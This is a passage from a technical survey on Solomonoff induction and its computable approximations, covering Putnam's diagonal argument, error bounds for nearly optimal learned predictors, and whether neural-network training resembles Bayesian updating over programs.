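However, Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, argues that this escape fails too, because a prediction is a ratio of two values of $M$. Suppose that one could also approximate the predictions from below. Feed the learner 1s and keep improving the estimates of its probability for another 1 until some estimate exceeds 0.5. This is bound to happen, since the learner converges on an endless run of 1s. Write down a 0 at that point, go back to 1s until an estimate exceeds 0.5 again, write down another 0, and so on. The procedure only ever waits for events that are sure to occur, so the sequence is computable. But at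 infinitely many places the learner gives a 1 more than half the probability and a 0 arrives, which contradicts the convergence theorem. So nobody can approximate the predictions from below. (Leike and Hutter had already proved this by a longer route.)

Approximations to the predictions eventually converge to the correct values, but anyone who wants a prediction has to stop somewhere. If a program can decide when to stop, the approximations and the stopping rule together form a computable predictor, which has a diagonal sequence like any other. Otherwise, the approximations have not made the ideal usable. Admitting every predictor that has approximations of this kind doesn't help either, because Putnam's original construction then works again, using an imaginary device that determines which programs halt. The two arguments together cover every higher level of uncomputability in the standard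 hierarchy.

Sterkenburg's doctoral thesis, *Universal prediction* (2018), concludes that one cannot interpret Solomonoff's definition as a universal prediction method. $M$ is reliable for all computable sources, even though nobody can compute its predictions, but an ordinary average over those sources is just as reliable and has no missing probability. $M$ had to include programs that stop printing to be computable from below, yet its predictions turned out not to be computable from below.

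### Neth's dilemma

Critics have long complained that Solomonoff's predictions depend on the choice of universal machine and cannot be computed. The standard replies are that predictions based on different machines converge on data from a computable source, and that all of them have computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that a defender cannot give both replies, because computable approximations do not always converge with one another.

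Putnam's construction shows why. For any computable approximation and its diagonal sequence, we can design a second learner that gives the program for that sequence some prior weight. On that sequence, the second learner's probability for the correct bit tends to 1, while the first learner's never exceeds 0.5. Both count as approximations to Solomonoff induction on suitable machines with suitable limits. Defenders who insist on universal convergence therefore have to accept an essentially uncomputable ideal, which Neth thinks cannot guide real agents. Settling for approximations means accepting that the choice of machine can matter forever, which brings back the subjectivity that convergence was supposed to remove.

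A learner that raises its limits as data arrive, trying longer programs and letting them run for longer, still has a diagonal sequence, because the schedule for raising the limits is itself computable. The learner never permanently excludes a program because of its length, but the program that prints the diagonal sequence is too slow for the schedule.

A more promising approach is to stop claiming that the approximations are universal. If two approximations are both proper Bayesian mixtures and both give the true source positive weight, then each converges to the source with probability 1, so they converge to each other, whatever machines they came from. Neth's argument is therefore not a problem for two researchers whose bounded priors both cover the source. This seems to answer much of the objection, but researchers must still choose the hypotheses, and that choice matters even for simple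 sequences. For example, the counting device and a learner with "01 repeated" on its list will disagree about 010101 for as long as the sequence continues.

Another option is to accept that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable and defend it as an ideal. Sterkenburg compares this with "ideal epistemology", the search for standards of rationality that limited reasoners can approach but never meet. The approximations approach $M$ as their limits grow. But the theory gives no reason to think that the one with larger limits, of two approximations that we can run, will predict the next thousand bits better. Neth finds this sort of guidance missing.

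### What the computable repairs keep

The obvious fix is to keep only programs of up to $L$ bits and run each for at most $t$ steps, which makes the sum finite. If a program within these limits produces the data, the learner's total log loss is at most the length of that program in bits, just as in the full theory. There is no guarantee for sources outside the limits. Every program may fail to match the data, and the formula for the next prediction then divides zero by zero.

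It also takes a lot of computation, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates, and a limit of 50 bits already allows about $2 \times 10^{15}$ of them. Choosing a narrower class with convenient mathematics reduces the computation. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) mentions MC-AIXI, an approximation to Hutter's AIXI agent in which Veness and colleagues replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture of context trees, which predict the next symbol from the last few. Other researchers train neural networks on the output of bounded programs, which moves most of the computation into training.

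*Levin search*, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, avoids setting limits in advance. It solves problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the time. If an $\ell$-bit program finds a solution in $t$ steps, the search finds one within about $2^\ell t$ steps, plus the time for checking. So it is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor, although for a 50-bit program this factor is about $10^{15}$. The guarantee covers search time but not prediction error, because a program that reproduces the data so far may still be wrong about the next bit.

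The *speed prior*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, builds the same tradeoff between length and time into its weights. A program of $\ell$ bits that takes $t$ steps gets a weight of roughly $2^{-\ell}/t$, so a program that is a million times slower counts as if it were about 20 bits longer. The prior is computable because very slow programs have so little weight that one can ignore them and still bound the error. Filan, Leike and Hutter showed in 2016 that a variant of it learns any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. But computing the prior itself can take doubly exponential time. Putnam's argument leads one to expect such a gap, since a learner that could predict every source as slow as itself would have to predict its own diagonal sequence.

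All these methods have to run a program to find out what it prints, but Bayesian theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every fact of logic and arithmetic, including what each program prints. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that no computable learner can satisfy this assumption. Suppose that a learner assigns probabilities to statements in a language that includes arithmetic, giving probability 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every arithmetical falsehood. If those probabilities could be defined in the language of arithmetic, arithmetical truth could be defined there too, as having probability 1. Alfred Tarski proved that this is impossible, so the probabilities are not definable in that language, let alone computable. The paper then weakens the framework by basing it on what is provable instead of what is true. The most natural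 version has definable probabilities, but they are still not computable.

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, lets a learner be uncertain even about provable statements until it has had time to work on them. It treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each day the learner sets a price between 0 and 1 for statements such as "the trillionth decimal digit of π is 7", while a theorem prover gradually proves more statements. The traders are all the strategies that a program can carry out in polynomial time. The learner succeeds if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that sets such prices. It works because each trader's orders must change smoothly with the prices, which ensures that at some set of prices the traders considered so far gain nothing.

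The prices converge, and their limits obey the laws of probability. If a program can quickly write out a series of provable statements, the learner learns to give them high prices soon after they are written, possibly long before anyone has proved them. Its limiting prices for strings of bits are also at least a constant fraction of $M$'s probabilities, so anyone who had those prices would have Solomonoff's guarantee too, but nobody has them on any particular day. The theory doesn't limit how long convergence takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

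A learner can still meet the definition when faced with Putnam's diagonal argument. The argument here uses a series of statements, one for each day, each of which is true exactly if the learner's price for it that day is below 0.5. The learner's prices for these statements tend to 0.5. It still loses about one bit on each statement, as any computable predictor does on its own diagonal sequence, but none of the traders can exploit it.

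### A learned predictor that is nearly right

A neural network doesn't use any of these methods. If it comes close to Bayesian prediction, it does so because training has pushed its log loss close to the minimum. Li and Teng ask how much of the ideal's guarantee still holds when the loss is only close to the minimum.

As in their account of in-context learning, each training sequence comes from a source $\mu$ drawn with probability $w_\mu$, and the best possible predictor is the Bayesian mixture $\xi$. The learned predictor $\rho$ has an average log loss at most $\eta$ bits above that of $\xi$, where $\eta$ is a total for the whole sequence and not a figure per symbol. They make no assumption about the network's design or about how anyone trained it. Let $S(\mu,\rho)$ be the expected total squared error of $\rho$ on data from $\mu$, counting the errors in the probabilities of all the possible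 symbols (for bits, this is twice the sum in the convergence theorem). Then

$$S(\mu,\rho) \;\le\; \frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right)$$

The factor in front is about 1.1. The first term in the brackets is the usual error from having to learn which source generates the data. The second is the error from imperfect training, and it is much larger when the source is rare. For a source with a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the total error is at most 14 for the ideal predictor and at most about 11,500 for a learned predictor within 0.01 bits of the optimum. With a universal prior, the second term grows like $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$, which doubles with each additional bit of the source's complexity.

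Li and Teng show that errors as large as this bound allows can occur. They take a source that always prints the same sequence, and an opening stretch of that sequence that has a tiny probability $q$ under the mixture. They then change the predictor so that it gives each bit a probability of 0.5 for the next $N$ steps after that opening. Few training sequences start that way, so each changed prediction adds at most $q$ bits to the average loss, and the predictor can make about $\eta/q$ of them without raising that loss by more than $\eta$. On the chosen source, however, it makes all of them. If $q$ is $2^{-20}$ and $\eta$ is 0.01, that is 10,485 bad predictions in a row. For the universal mixture, Li and Teng find infinitely many sources that allow this. Each one prints a marker, then a string with no short description, and then 0s forever. The learned predictor can predict the marker and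 the string as well as the ideal does, and then give each bit in a long run of 0s a probability of 0.5.

The expected extra error is small, at most $\eta\ln 2$ (0.007 in the example), if the test sources are drawn with the same probabilities as the training sources. The two results are compatible because the source with the spoiled predictions adds an error of about 5,200 but is drawn only once in a million times.

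Between these extremes, the limit on extra error depends on how much more common a source is in the test than in training. Suppose a family of tasks makes up 0.1% of the training mixture and the test consists only of that family. With $\eta$ at 0.01, the average error exceeds that of an ideal predictor built for that family by at most about 28. If the family's share of the training data rises to 10% and $\eta$ stays the same, the limit falls to about 3. Li and Teng present this as an argument for adding data on important but rare tasks.

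The same theorem applies to the choice of universal machine, and so to Neth's dilemma. A predictor trained for one machine's prior keeps an average guarantee under another's, but with $\eta$ multiplied by up to $4^c$, where $c$ is the largest difference in bits between the two machines' description lengths. For a difference of 10 bits, $4^c$ is about a million. So approximations for different machines can stay close on average, but only if the machines are very similar or the training is extremely good.

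By Putnam's argument, no computable predictor can satisfy the assumption of a finite $\eta$ on sequences of unlimited length. If a computable predictor stayed within a finite $\eta$ of the universal mixture on such sequences, its total error would be finite on every computable sequence. But it makes a large error on every bit of its own diagonal sequence, which is computable. The assumption can hold for sequences of a fixed length, and Suwandi works with those. He shows that the worst-case penalty remains even if one considers only computable predictors, choosing a different predictor for each source and length.

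For a real language model, $\eta$ may be large. An excess of 0.001 bits per token would be an excellent result, but over 100,000 tokens it adds up to 100 bits. For a source with a weight of one in a million, the theorem then limits the total squared error to about 100 million. The total over that many tokens can't exceed 200,000 anyway, so the limit gives no information about the error on that source. Nobody can measure $\eta$ for ordinary text, because nobody knows the true mixture. Suwandi warns that a low loss on the training data doesn't establish that $\eta$ is small.

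With finite training data, a predictor may also give an event it has never seen a probability of zero, and its log loss becomes infinite if that event occurs. Li and Teng therefore switch to squared error, and prove that the expected contribution of limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. However, the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If all sequences of 100 bits are possible, this probability is at most $2^{-100}$, and the bound only begins to help at around $10^{60}$ training sequences. Real learners may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. It also covers only test sequences of the same length as the training sequences.

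Li and Teng suggest two ways to protect rare sources. If the training data are labelled by kind of task, one can minimise the worst excess loss over the kinds instead of the average. Without labels, one can minimise the average of a higher power of the log loss, which penalises rare, large losses more heavily. With the square, the penalty $\eta/w_\mu$ becomes its square root, so a penalty of 10,000 would become 100. However, $\eta$ now measures the excess in the new objective, and there is a further term that grows slowly with the length of the sequence.

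The paper contains no experiments. Li and Teng say they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they then checked and revised. They think their results help explain why language models get high average scores on benchmarks and still fail on unusual tasks. The theorems allow for that pattern, but it could have many other causes, and nobody has yet measured whether the failures occur where $\eta/w_\mu$ is large.

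Suwandi extends the analysis to agents that act on their predictions. An agent's choices affect what it sees next, so it may often reach situations that were rare in training even if its environment was common. If the agent reaches some situation 100 times as often as the policy that collected the training data, the limit on the error from imperfect training can be 100 times as high, and in the worst case this multiplies the factor for a rare environment. But if nothing the agent observes before a prediction helps to tell the environments apart, the rarity of its environment doesn't raise the limit. The training loss doesn't constrain predictions in situations that the training policy never reached. An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward will tend to choose actions whose results the predictor overrates.

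## Is training a network like Bayesian updating over programs?

Li and Teng assume a network whose average loss is already close to the minimum and don't address how training gets it there. Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights, without a list of hypotheses or a posterior. Training could still amount to Bayesian updating over programs if random starting weights favoured functions with short descriptions, if training reached each function with roughly its posterior probability, and if the network's predictions changed during training as they would under exact conditioning. There is good evidence that random weights favour simple functions. The evidence on how often training reaches each function is mixed, and the changes in predictions during training only weakly resemble exact conditioning.

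### What functions do random weights produce?

Each setting of a network's weights determines the function it computes. If we draw the weights at random many times, the frequency of each function estimates the network's prior, which is the probability $P(f)$ that it computes $f$ before training on any data. This is impractical for a network that takes photographs as input, because almost no function turns up twice. Mingard, Rees and colleagues therefore used networks with seven input bits and one output bit in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025). Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so a function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) such functions.

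Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so they scored each list with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns. A list of 128 zeros gets a low score and a list of coin flips a high one. They then drew the weights of a ten-layer network 100 million times from a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability of getting a function falls roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its score. Solomonoff's prior has the same form, with the length of an object's shortest program in place of the score. The number of lists with score $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so the two trends cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complicated one, whereas a list made by coin flips is nearly always complicated.

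Even a slightly weaker bias towards simple functions would upset the cancellation. If the probability fell as $2^{-0.9K}$, functions with a score of 100 would together be about 1,000 times as probable as the simplest ones. Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias because their units apply an S-shaped function called tanh, and large initial weights push tanh networks into a chaotic regime. When the initial weights have a standard deviation of 8, each of the simplest functions is still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but a random network is far more likely to compute a complicated function because there are so many of them.

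They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until every training answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training answers, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one on simple targets. Both did badly on very complex targets. Over 1,000 random starts, the function that the strongly biased network found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network typically found more complex functions.

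Earlier work could measure this bias but could hardly vary it, so some other property of networks might have explained their success. Changing the initial weights varies the bias, but it also changes the path of gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues therefore made a prediction that doesn't involve gradient descent. They multiplied the measured prior for each level of complexity by an estimate of how likely the best functions at that level were to fit the training data. This prediction matched the main features of the functions that the trained networks learned, for three targets and several sizes of training set. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs also did worse as the initial weights grew, although nobody can calculate the likelihoods for those tasks.

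So there is an Occam's razor in the starting weights. It falls short of Solomonoff's prior in a way that matters for the theorems, though. Mingard and colleagues describe the bias as an upper limit,

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

with constants $a$ and $b$. Complicated functions cannot be common, but a function with a short description may still be rare. Solomonoff's convergence theorem depends on a lower limit, which gives every computable source a weight of at least about $2^{-K}$. A ten-layer network also does a fixed amount of computation, as a circuit does, whereas a program can loop for as long as it likes. Some functions with very short programs need enormous circuits.

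### Does training end where the posterior says it should?

If a network has to fit every training example, the posterior is the prior restricted to functions that fit them all. In principle, one could sample it by drawing random weights until a network got every example right. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, used a shortcut. A random network with infinitely wide layers is a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. For squared error, the posterior of a Gaussian process has an exact formula. They compared samples from this posterior with networks trained by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples.

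The main task was to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones after 10,000 training examples. Two functions counted as the same if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which leaves about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible functions. The team trained a network with two hidden layers a million times from different starting weights, and drew a million samples from the posterior. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both cases, and each function's two probabilities typically agreed within a factor of ten. The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the posterior samples 1.61%. Other training methods, network designs and datasets gave similar, though sometimes looser, agreement.

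However, nearly all the functions involved label most digits correctly and differ only on a few hard images. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images are roughly independent, so multiplying the error rates for single images gives a good estimate of how often those errors occur together. Training and the posterior may therefore agree about whole functions largely because they agree about which images are hard, and how hard. That is a real similarity, but a smaller one than one might infer from a figure like $10^{30}$.

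Even if the match were perfect, a single trained network would be one draw from the posterior, whereas an ideal Bayesian learner averages over the whole posterior. In the bag-of-coins example, suppose a learner draws one hypothesis after seven heads and sticks to it. In 56% of cases it gives another head a probability of 1, and in the rest it gives 0.5. Only the average over many such learners comes to the ideal learner's 0.78.

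Networks of ordinary width have no exact formula for the posterior, so researchers sample it with *Langevin dynamics*, which adds random noise of a set size to every gradient step. In the long run, it visits each region of weights in proportion to that region's posterior probability. SGD looks similar because the random choice of batches makes its steps noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how SGD with a fixed learning rate approaches an optimum and then bounces around it, and shows how to tune SGD so that this movement approximates a posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would follow Langevin dynamics if its noise stayed constant and were equally strong in all directions. In practice, SGD's noise has more structure than this.

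In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues sampled posteriors for image and text classifiers of ordinary width, and the samples predicted worse than networks trained by SGD. Predictions improved when they used a "cold" posterior, the posterior raised to the power $1/T$ for some temperature $T$ below 1. At $T = 0.1$ every example counts ten times, which a Bayesian with the right prior and likelihood would expect to make predictions worse. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021 with far more computation. Their samples predicted better than ordinary training without any cooling, and they traced most of the cold-posterior effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The same samples did surprisingly badly on corrupted images. The two studies conflict on whether the posterior predicts better or worse than SGD, but in both its predictions differed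 from SGD's.

Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, observed that late in training the weights drift more slowly than a random walk would, so plain Langevin dynamics cannot describe them. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, where some places are hard to reach. Suppose that the diffusion rate $D$ is roughly constant within some region. With the units chosen suitably, the chance of finding the weights at $w$ then settles to

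$$p(w) \propto e^{-L(w)/D}$$

where $L$ is the average training loss. For $m$ examples, the Bayesian posterior is the prior times $e^{-mL(w)}$. Apart from the prior, SGD would then sample a posterior with temperature $mD$. How large $D$ is depends on the local geometry, which they describe with *singular learning theory*, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many weight settings give the same function. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient $\lambda$. Near a good solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks as $\epsilon^\lambda$, so a small $\lambda$ means that many nearby settings are almost as good.

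The derivation assumes large batches, long training and a region where $\lambda$ is constant. It also describes only how the weights spread out within a region. The function a network learns depends more on which region training enters, which a local steady state does not determine.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call it "likely false" that training a real network samples from the posterior. Langevin dynamics would take unrealistically long to reach the posterior, and SGD's distribution over weights differs from it even within a single basin, their term for a region that leads down to the same low-loss solutions. They endorse a weaker claim, that the probability of training ending in a basin is proportional to the basin's share of the prior.

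To measure such shares, Scherlis and Belrose estimate how much of the starting distribution gives nearly the same predictions as a particular trained network. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they get one part in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. As a description length, that is about 1.2 billion bits, more than it would take to list the model's 31 million weights at 32 bits each. Their method tends to underestimate volumes, so the true share may be far larger. Comparisons between networks may be more reliable. They found that networks which had overfitted their training data occupied smaller volumes than those which generalised well, as the weaker claim predicts. But a link between volume and good predictions does not establish that training selects basins by volume.

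Theorists in 2026 still use the Bayesian posterior to model training, but they usually change the training to match it. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) derives equations that describe both Bayesian inference and the final weights after Langevin training, and notes that the noise in ordinary SGD is different. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) tests a Bayesian theory of how transformers learn to copy earlier tokens, also on networks trained with Langevin noise. Langevin training is designed to sample the posterior if it runs for long enough, so agreement with the theory confirms the calculations but provides little evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way.

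### Do beliefs move in the same way?

Suppose that a learner receives a fixed set of labelled examples, and that each hypothesis treats the labels as independent of one another. The posterior is then

$$P(f \mid S) \propto P(f)\prod_{i} P(y_i \mid x_i, f)$$

and the order of the factors makes no difference to their product. Two ideal learners that receive the same examples in different orders may disagree halfway through, but they end with identical beliefs. (Solomonoff's programs can also predict the order in which the examples arrive, and then the order is itself evidence.)

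Gradient descent can give different results when the same data arrive in a different order. Consider a network whose output is a single weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway to the latest target at each training step. The targets 1 and then 0 take the weight to 0.5 and back to 0.25, while the opposite order leaves it at 0.5. An ideal Bayesian learner with a normal prior centred on 0, and a variance of 1 for both the prior and the noise, ends at 1/3 in either order. After a hundred 1s followed by ten 0s, the network's weight is about 0.001, while the Bayesian estimate is 0.90.

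The single weight no longer reflects the hundred 1s. Full-sized networks lose earlier learning in much the same way. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described an early case in 1989, in which a network learned to add one to small numbers, then learned to add two, and lost the first skill. An exact posterior can't lose evidence like this, because every past example remains as a factor in the product, even when new evidence outweighs it.

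Engineers reduce the effect of data order by shuffling the data and training on it repeatedly in small steps, but some effect can remain. Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams found in 2020 that networks trained first on half of a dataset and then on all of it generalised worse than networks trained on all of it from the start, although both had fitted the full dataset by the end.

The resemblance is closer in the order in which networks acquire patterns. Early in training, according to a 2019 study by Dimitris Kalimeris and colleagues, a simple linear rule accounts for nearly all of a network's improvement, and more complicated functions come later. A Bayesian learner also tends to move from simple hypotheses to complicated ones, and singular learning theory describes how. After $n$ examples, the posterior weight of a region of weight space is roughly

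$$e^{-(nL + \lambda \ln n)}$$

where $L$ is the lowest average loss in that region. Compare a simple region with a complicated one whose loss is 0.01 nats lower per example but whose $\lambda$ is greater by 5. With little data, the simple region has more weight. The complicated one overtakes it when $0.01n = 5\ln n$, at about 4,170 examples. Over a span of about 500 examples around that point, the odds go from nine to one for the simple region to nine to one against it. Such a rapid switch is a *Bayesian phase transition*.

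In 2023, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues compared these transitions with abrupt changes during SGD. They used a toy network that compresses several features into two dimensions. In good solutions, the weights form the corners of regular polygons. As the amount of data grows, the posterior moves from some polygons to others with lower loss and larger $\lambda$. During SGD, the network stays for a while near the same arrangements and also tends to move from high loss and low complexity to low loss and high complexity. They conjectured that the jumps in training have matching transitions in the posterior.

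Even where the stages match, they have different causes. The posterior changes as more examples arrive, while SGD changes the network by taking more steps, often over examples it has already processed many times. "Grokking" shows this difference. Alethea Power and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for an arithmetic operation such as division modulo 97. In one run, the network fitted the training entries within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to get the held-out entries right. No new evidence arrived in between, so an exact posterior would not have changed. One can explain the delay as a slow sampler taking a long time to reach the part of weight space where most of the posterior lies. On that explanation, though, the posterior describes only where training may eventually arrive, and the timing depends on the search.

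### From weight settings to programs

The measurements on seven-bit functions raise the question of why random weights favour simple functions in the first place. Singular learning theory and Solomonoff induction suggest the same answer, which Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, works out. (The second abbreviation stands for algorithmic information theory.)

A uniform prior over all 50-bit programs favours simple behaviour because more programs produce it. If a program uses only its first 10 bits, the other 40 can be anything, so $2^{40}$ of the $2^{50}$ programs behave identically. Together they have probability $2^{-10}$, the same as Solomonoff's prior gives a 10-bit program. Similarly, a function that depends on only a few of a network's weights leaves the others free to vary, so it fills a larger volume of weight space.

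Bushnaq turns this into a bound for an ideal Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are the weight settings of a network. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a large cube of weights, receives inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and predicts a yes-or-no label for each before seeing it. Some program $\mu$ generates the labels, possibly at random. For any weight setting $w^*$ and any tolerance $\epsilon$, the learner's total expected log loss is at most

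$$C(w^*,\epsilon) + N\epsilon + \sum_{n=1}^{N} H\bigl(\mu(\cdot\mid x_n),\, f(\cdot\mid x_n,w^*)\bigr)$$

The first term is $-\log_2$ of the fraction of weight settings in the cube whose predictions match those of $w^*$. A setting matches if its log-probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of those of $w^*$ for both labels on every possible input. The last term is the expected loss of a network with weights fixed at $w^*$.

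Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and a good solution requires 100 of them to each lie in a particular thousandth of its range, while the rest can take any value. Then $C$ is about 1,000 bits. If all 1,000 weights had to be that precise, $C$ would be about 10,000 bits. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001 and 100,000 examples, the learner's total loss is at most 1,100 bits more than the first solution's, or 0.011 bits per example.

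The proof follows that of Solomonoff's theorem, with the settings that match $w^*$ in place of the true source. Unlike the standard results of singular learning theory, it does not require independent inputs from a fixed distribution or an infinite amount of data, so the bound still holds if a classifier trained on outdoor photographs is then given indoor ones. But like Solomonoff's theorem, the bound limits the total loss and not its timing, so most of the loss could come just after the change. It also assumes that the learner keeps updating after every label, whereas engineers usually freeze a network's weights before using it.

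The bound applies to exact Bayesian learning, not to SGD. It also doesn't establish that a network's prior resembles a prior over programs, since Bushnaq defines a network so broadly that a family of polynomials would qualify. He offers two conjectures about how the two priors are related. The first is that a Bayesian learner over programs with limited time and memory does as well as the Bayesian network, up to a penalty for describing the network's design to the computer. He expects something like this to be true, because a computer can simulate a network. The second is the reverse, that the Bayesian network does as well as the learner over programs. He thinks this is "likely false" for arbitrary designs.

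The comparison with Bayesian updating over programs might hold for networks that can run programs, such as recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, or transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq expected this to be easy to prove for those transformers but has not found a proof. A network that simulates a program has spare weights, and it is hard to ensure that they don't disturb the computation, whatever their values. His attempts at a proof multiply the program's length by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.5, a 100-bit program would have a guaranteed prior weight of only $2^{-150}$ instead of $2^{-100}$.

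Some researchers already describe deep learning as a search over programs, although this has not been proved. Linear regression and decision trees search narrow classes of functions chosen to suit the problem. Large networks can express practically any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, yet training still finds good solutions. Researchers also sometimes find parts inside trained networks that work together like an algorithm. A search of a nearly universal class that prefers simple solutions closely resembles Solomonoff induction. Proponents accept that gradient descent can't be trying programs one by one, and think it assembles them from parts. This argument from resemblance explains why someone might look for a theorem, but a preference for fairly simple functions made of reusable parts is much weaker than Solomonoff's prior.

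### Hidden parity

In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob debate an earlier version of Bushnaq's argument, in which SGD was an approximation to the Bayesian learner that takes little compute. Hänni objects that SGD is a different algorithm altogether, because it searches locally and can only reach solutions through a series of small improvements. His example is a network that has to learn which of its input bits have been combined by XOR.

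Suppose that every input is a string of 50 random bits, and the label is 1 if a hidden subset of the 50 positions contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. There are $2^{50}$ possible subsets. Each example rules out about half of the wrong subsets that remain, so after 60 examples the chance that any wrong subset survives is below 1 in 1,000. A computer can then find the right subset in an instant by solving a system of linear equations. The labeling function also has a short description, with 50 bits for the subset plus a little for the rule.

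Gradient descent gets almost no information from the same examples. Write the labels as $+1$ and $-1$, let $\chi_S(x)$ be the correct label if the secret subset is $S$, and let $g(x)$ be the rate at which the network's output changes with one of its weights. With squared error, the gradient depends on the secret only through the average of $\chi_S(x)\,g(x)$ over inputs. The $2^{50}$ labelling rules are uncorrelated with one another, so no function can correlate much with more than a few of them, and

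$$\frac{1}{2^{50}}\sum_{S}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\chi_S(x)\,g(x)\bigr]^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(x)^2\bigr]}{2^{50}}$$

For a typical subset, the informative part of the gradient is about $2^{-25}$ (roughly $3 \times 10^{-8}$) times the size of $g$. Averaging over $m$ examples leaves a random error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ times the size of $g$, so the signal only emerges from the noise at around $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, examples. Until then, the network's weights change in much the same way whichever subset is the secret one. Getting half the subset right does not lower the loss, so there is no slope for training to follow.

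Bushnaq's bound implies that exact Bayesian learning on the same network would succeed. By a rough count, 50 hidden units with about 2,600 weights can compute any of these parities at 30 bits of precision per weight, so $C$ is at most about 80,000 bits. With a tolerance of 0.01, the Bayesian learner's average loss over a million examples is at most about 0.09 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing. So gradient descent can fail to find a solution even when the solution has enough volume for exact Bayesian learning to succeed.

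The parity example is extreme. If the secret subset contains only three positions, there are 19,600 candidates, the typical signal is about 1/140, and a network can pick it up. Most real tasks also reward partial solutions. A language model that has learned which words are common predicts better than one that hasn't, and can go on to learn grammar. The disagreement is about how many useful programs are like parity. Hänni thinks that most mathematical concepts are, and that SGD could not invent them at any feasible scale. He says people mostly come up with such concepts by thinking about which concept would help.

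Bushnaq replies that local steps can add up to a search that isn't local. Someone who wants to build a car uses habits of thought they acquired earlier, perhaps by small adjustments, rather than altering random designs until one drives. Those habits can eventually include formal logic. Vaintrob similarly says that a network that has already learned some language and logic could solve parity in polynomial time, by a roundabout route. This seems right, but it gives up the claim that SGD approximates Bayesian updating. The efficient search would take place in the trained network's reasoning, and training would only have to produce a network that can reason.

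Vaintrob thinks that what a network learns depends more on which solutions SGD can find than on the prior. In his view, training favors efficient solutions only among small changes to the network's current solution, so explaining what a network learned requires explaining how training got there from a random start. Bushnaq agreed that training does not sample the Bayesian prior correctly and called his original account a simplified first sketch.

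Hänni also doubts that Bayesian learning over weights generalises well enough to explain deep learning, even if SGD did approximate it. He calculates, loosely by his own account, that infinitely wide Bayesian networks fit functions of bits with a fixed set of parities, weighted by how many bits each one involves. He compares this to fitting a polynomial, and suspects that it generalises poorly because such networks never learn intermediate steps. The posterior in the digit experiments of Mingard and colleagues also came from infinitely wide networks. If Hänni is right, SGD's agreement with it would mean that on easy image tasks SGD behaves like a smooth curve-fitter, which has little to do with programs. In their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues say that SGD probably lets networks learn new features, and that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 likely comes from biases of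 the training method that the prior does not contain.

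## Do trained networks update like Bayesians when the right answer is known?

Training resembles Bayesian updating only loosely, but it can produce a network that updates almost exactly as a Bayesian would on what it reads. If each training sequence uses a new coin from the bag, the network with the lowest possible log loss gives another head a probability of 0.78 after seven heads, as the ideal learner does. The reason lies in how log loss works. Suppose that another head follows in a share $p$ of the sequences that open with seven heads, and that the network gives it a probability of $q$. The network's average log loss at that point, in bits, is

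$$-p\log_2 q-(1-p)\log_2(1-q)=H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The *entropy* $H(p)$ is the loss that no predictor can avoid. The *divergence* $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so gradient descent pushes $q$ towards $p$. Bayes' rule calculates exactly the share $p$, and the same holds for every other opening.

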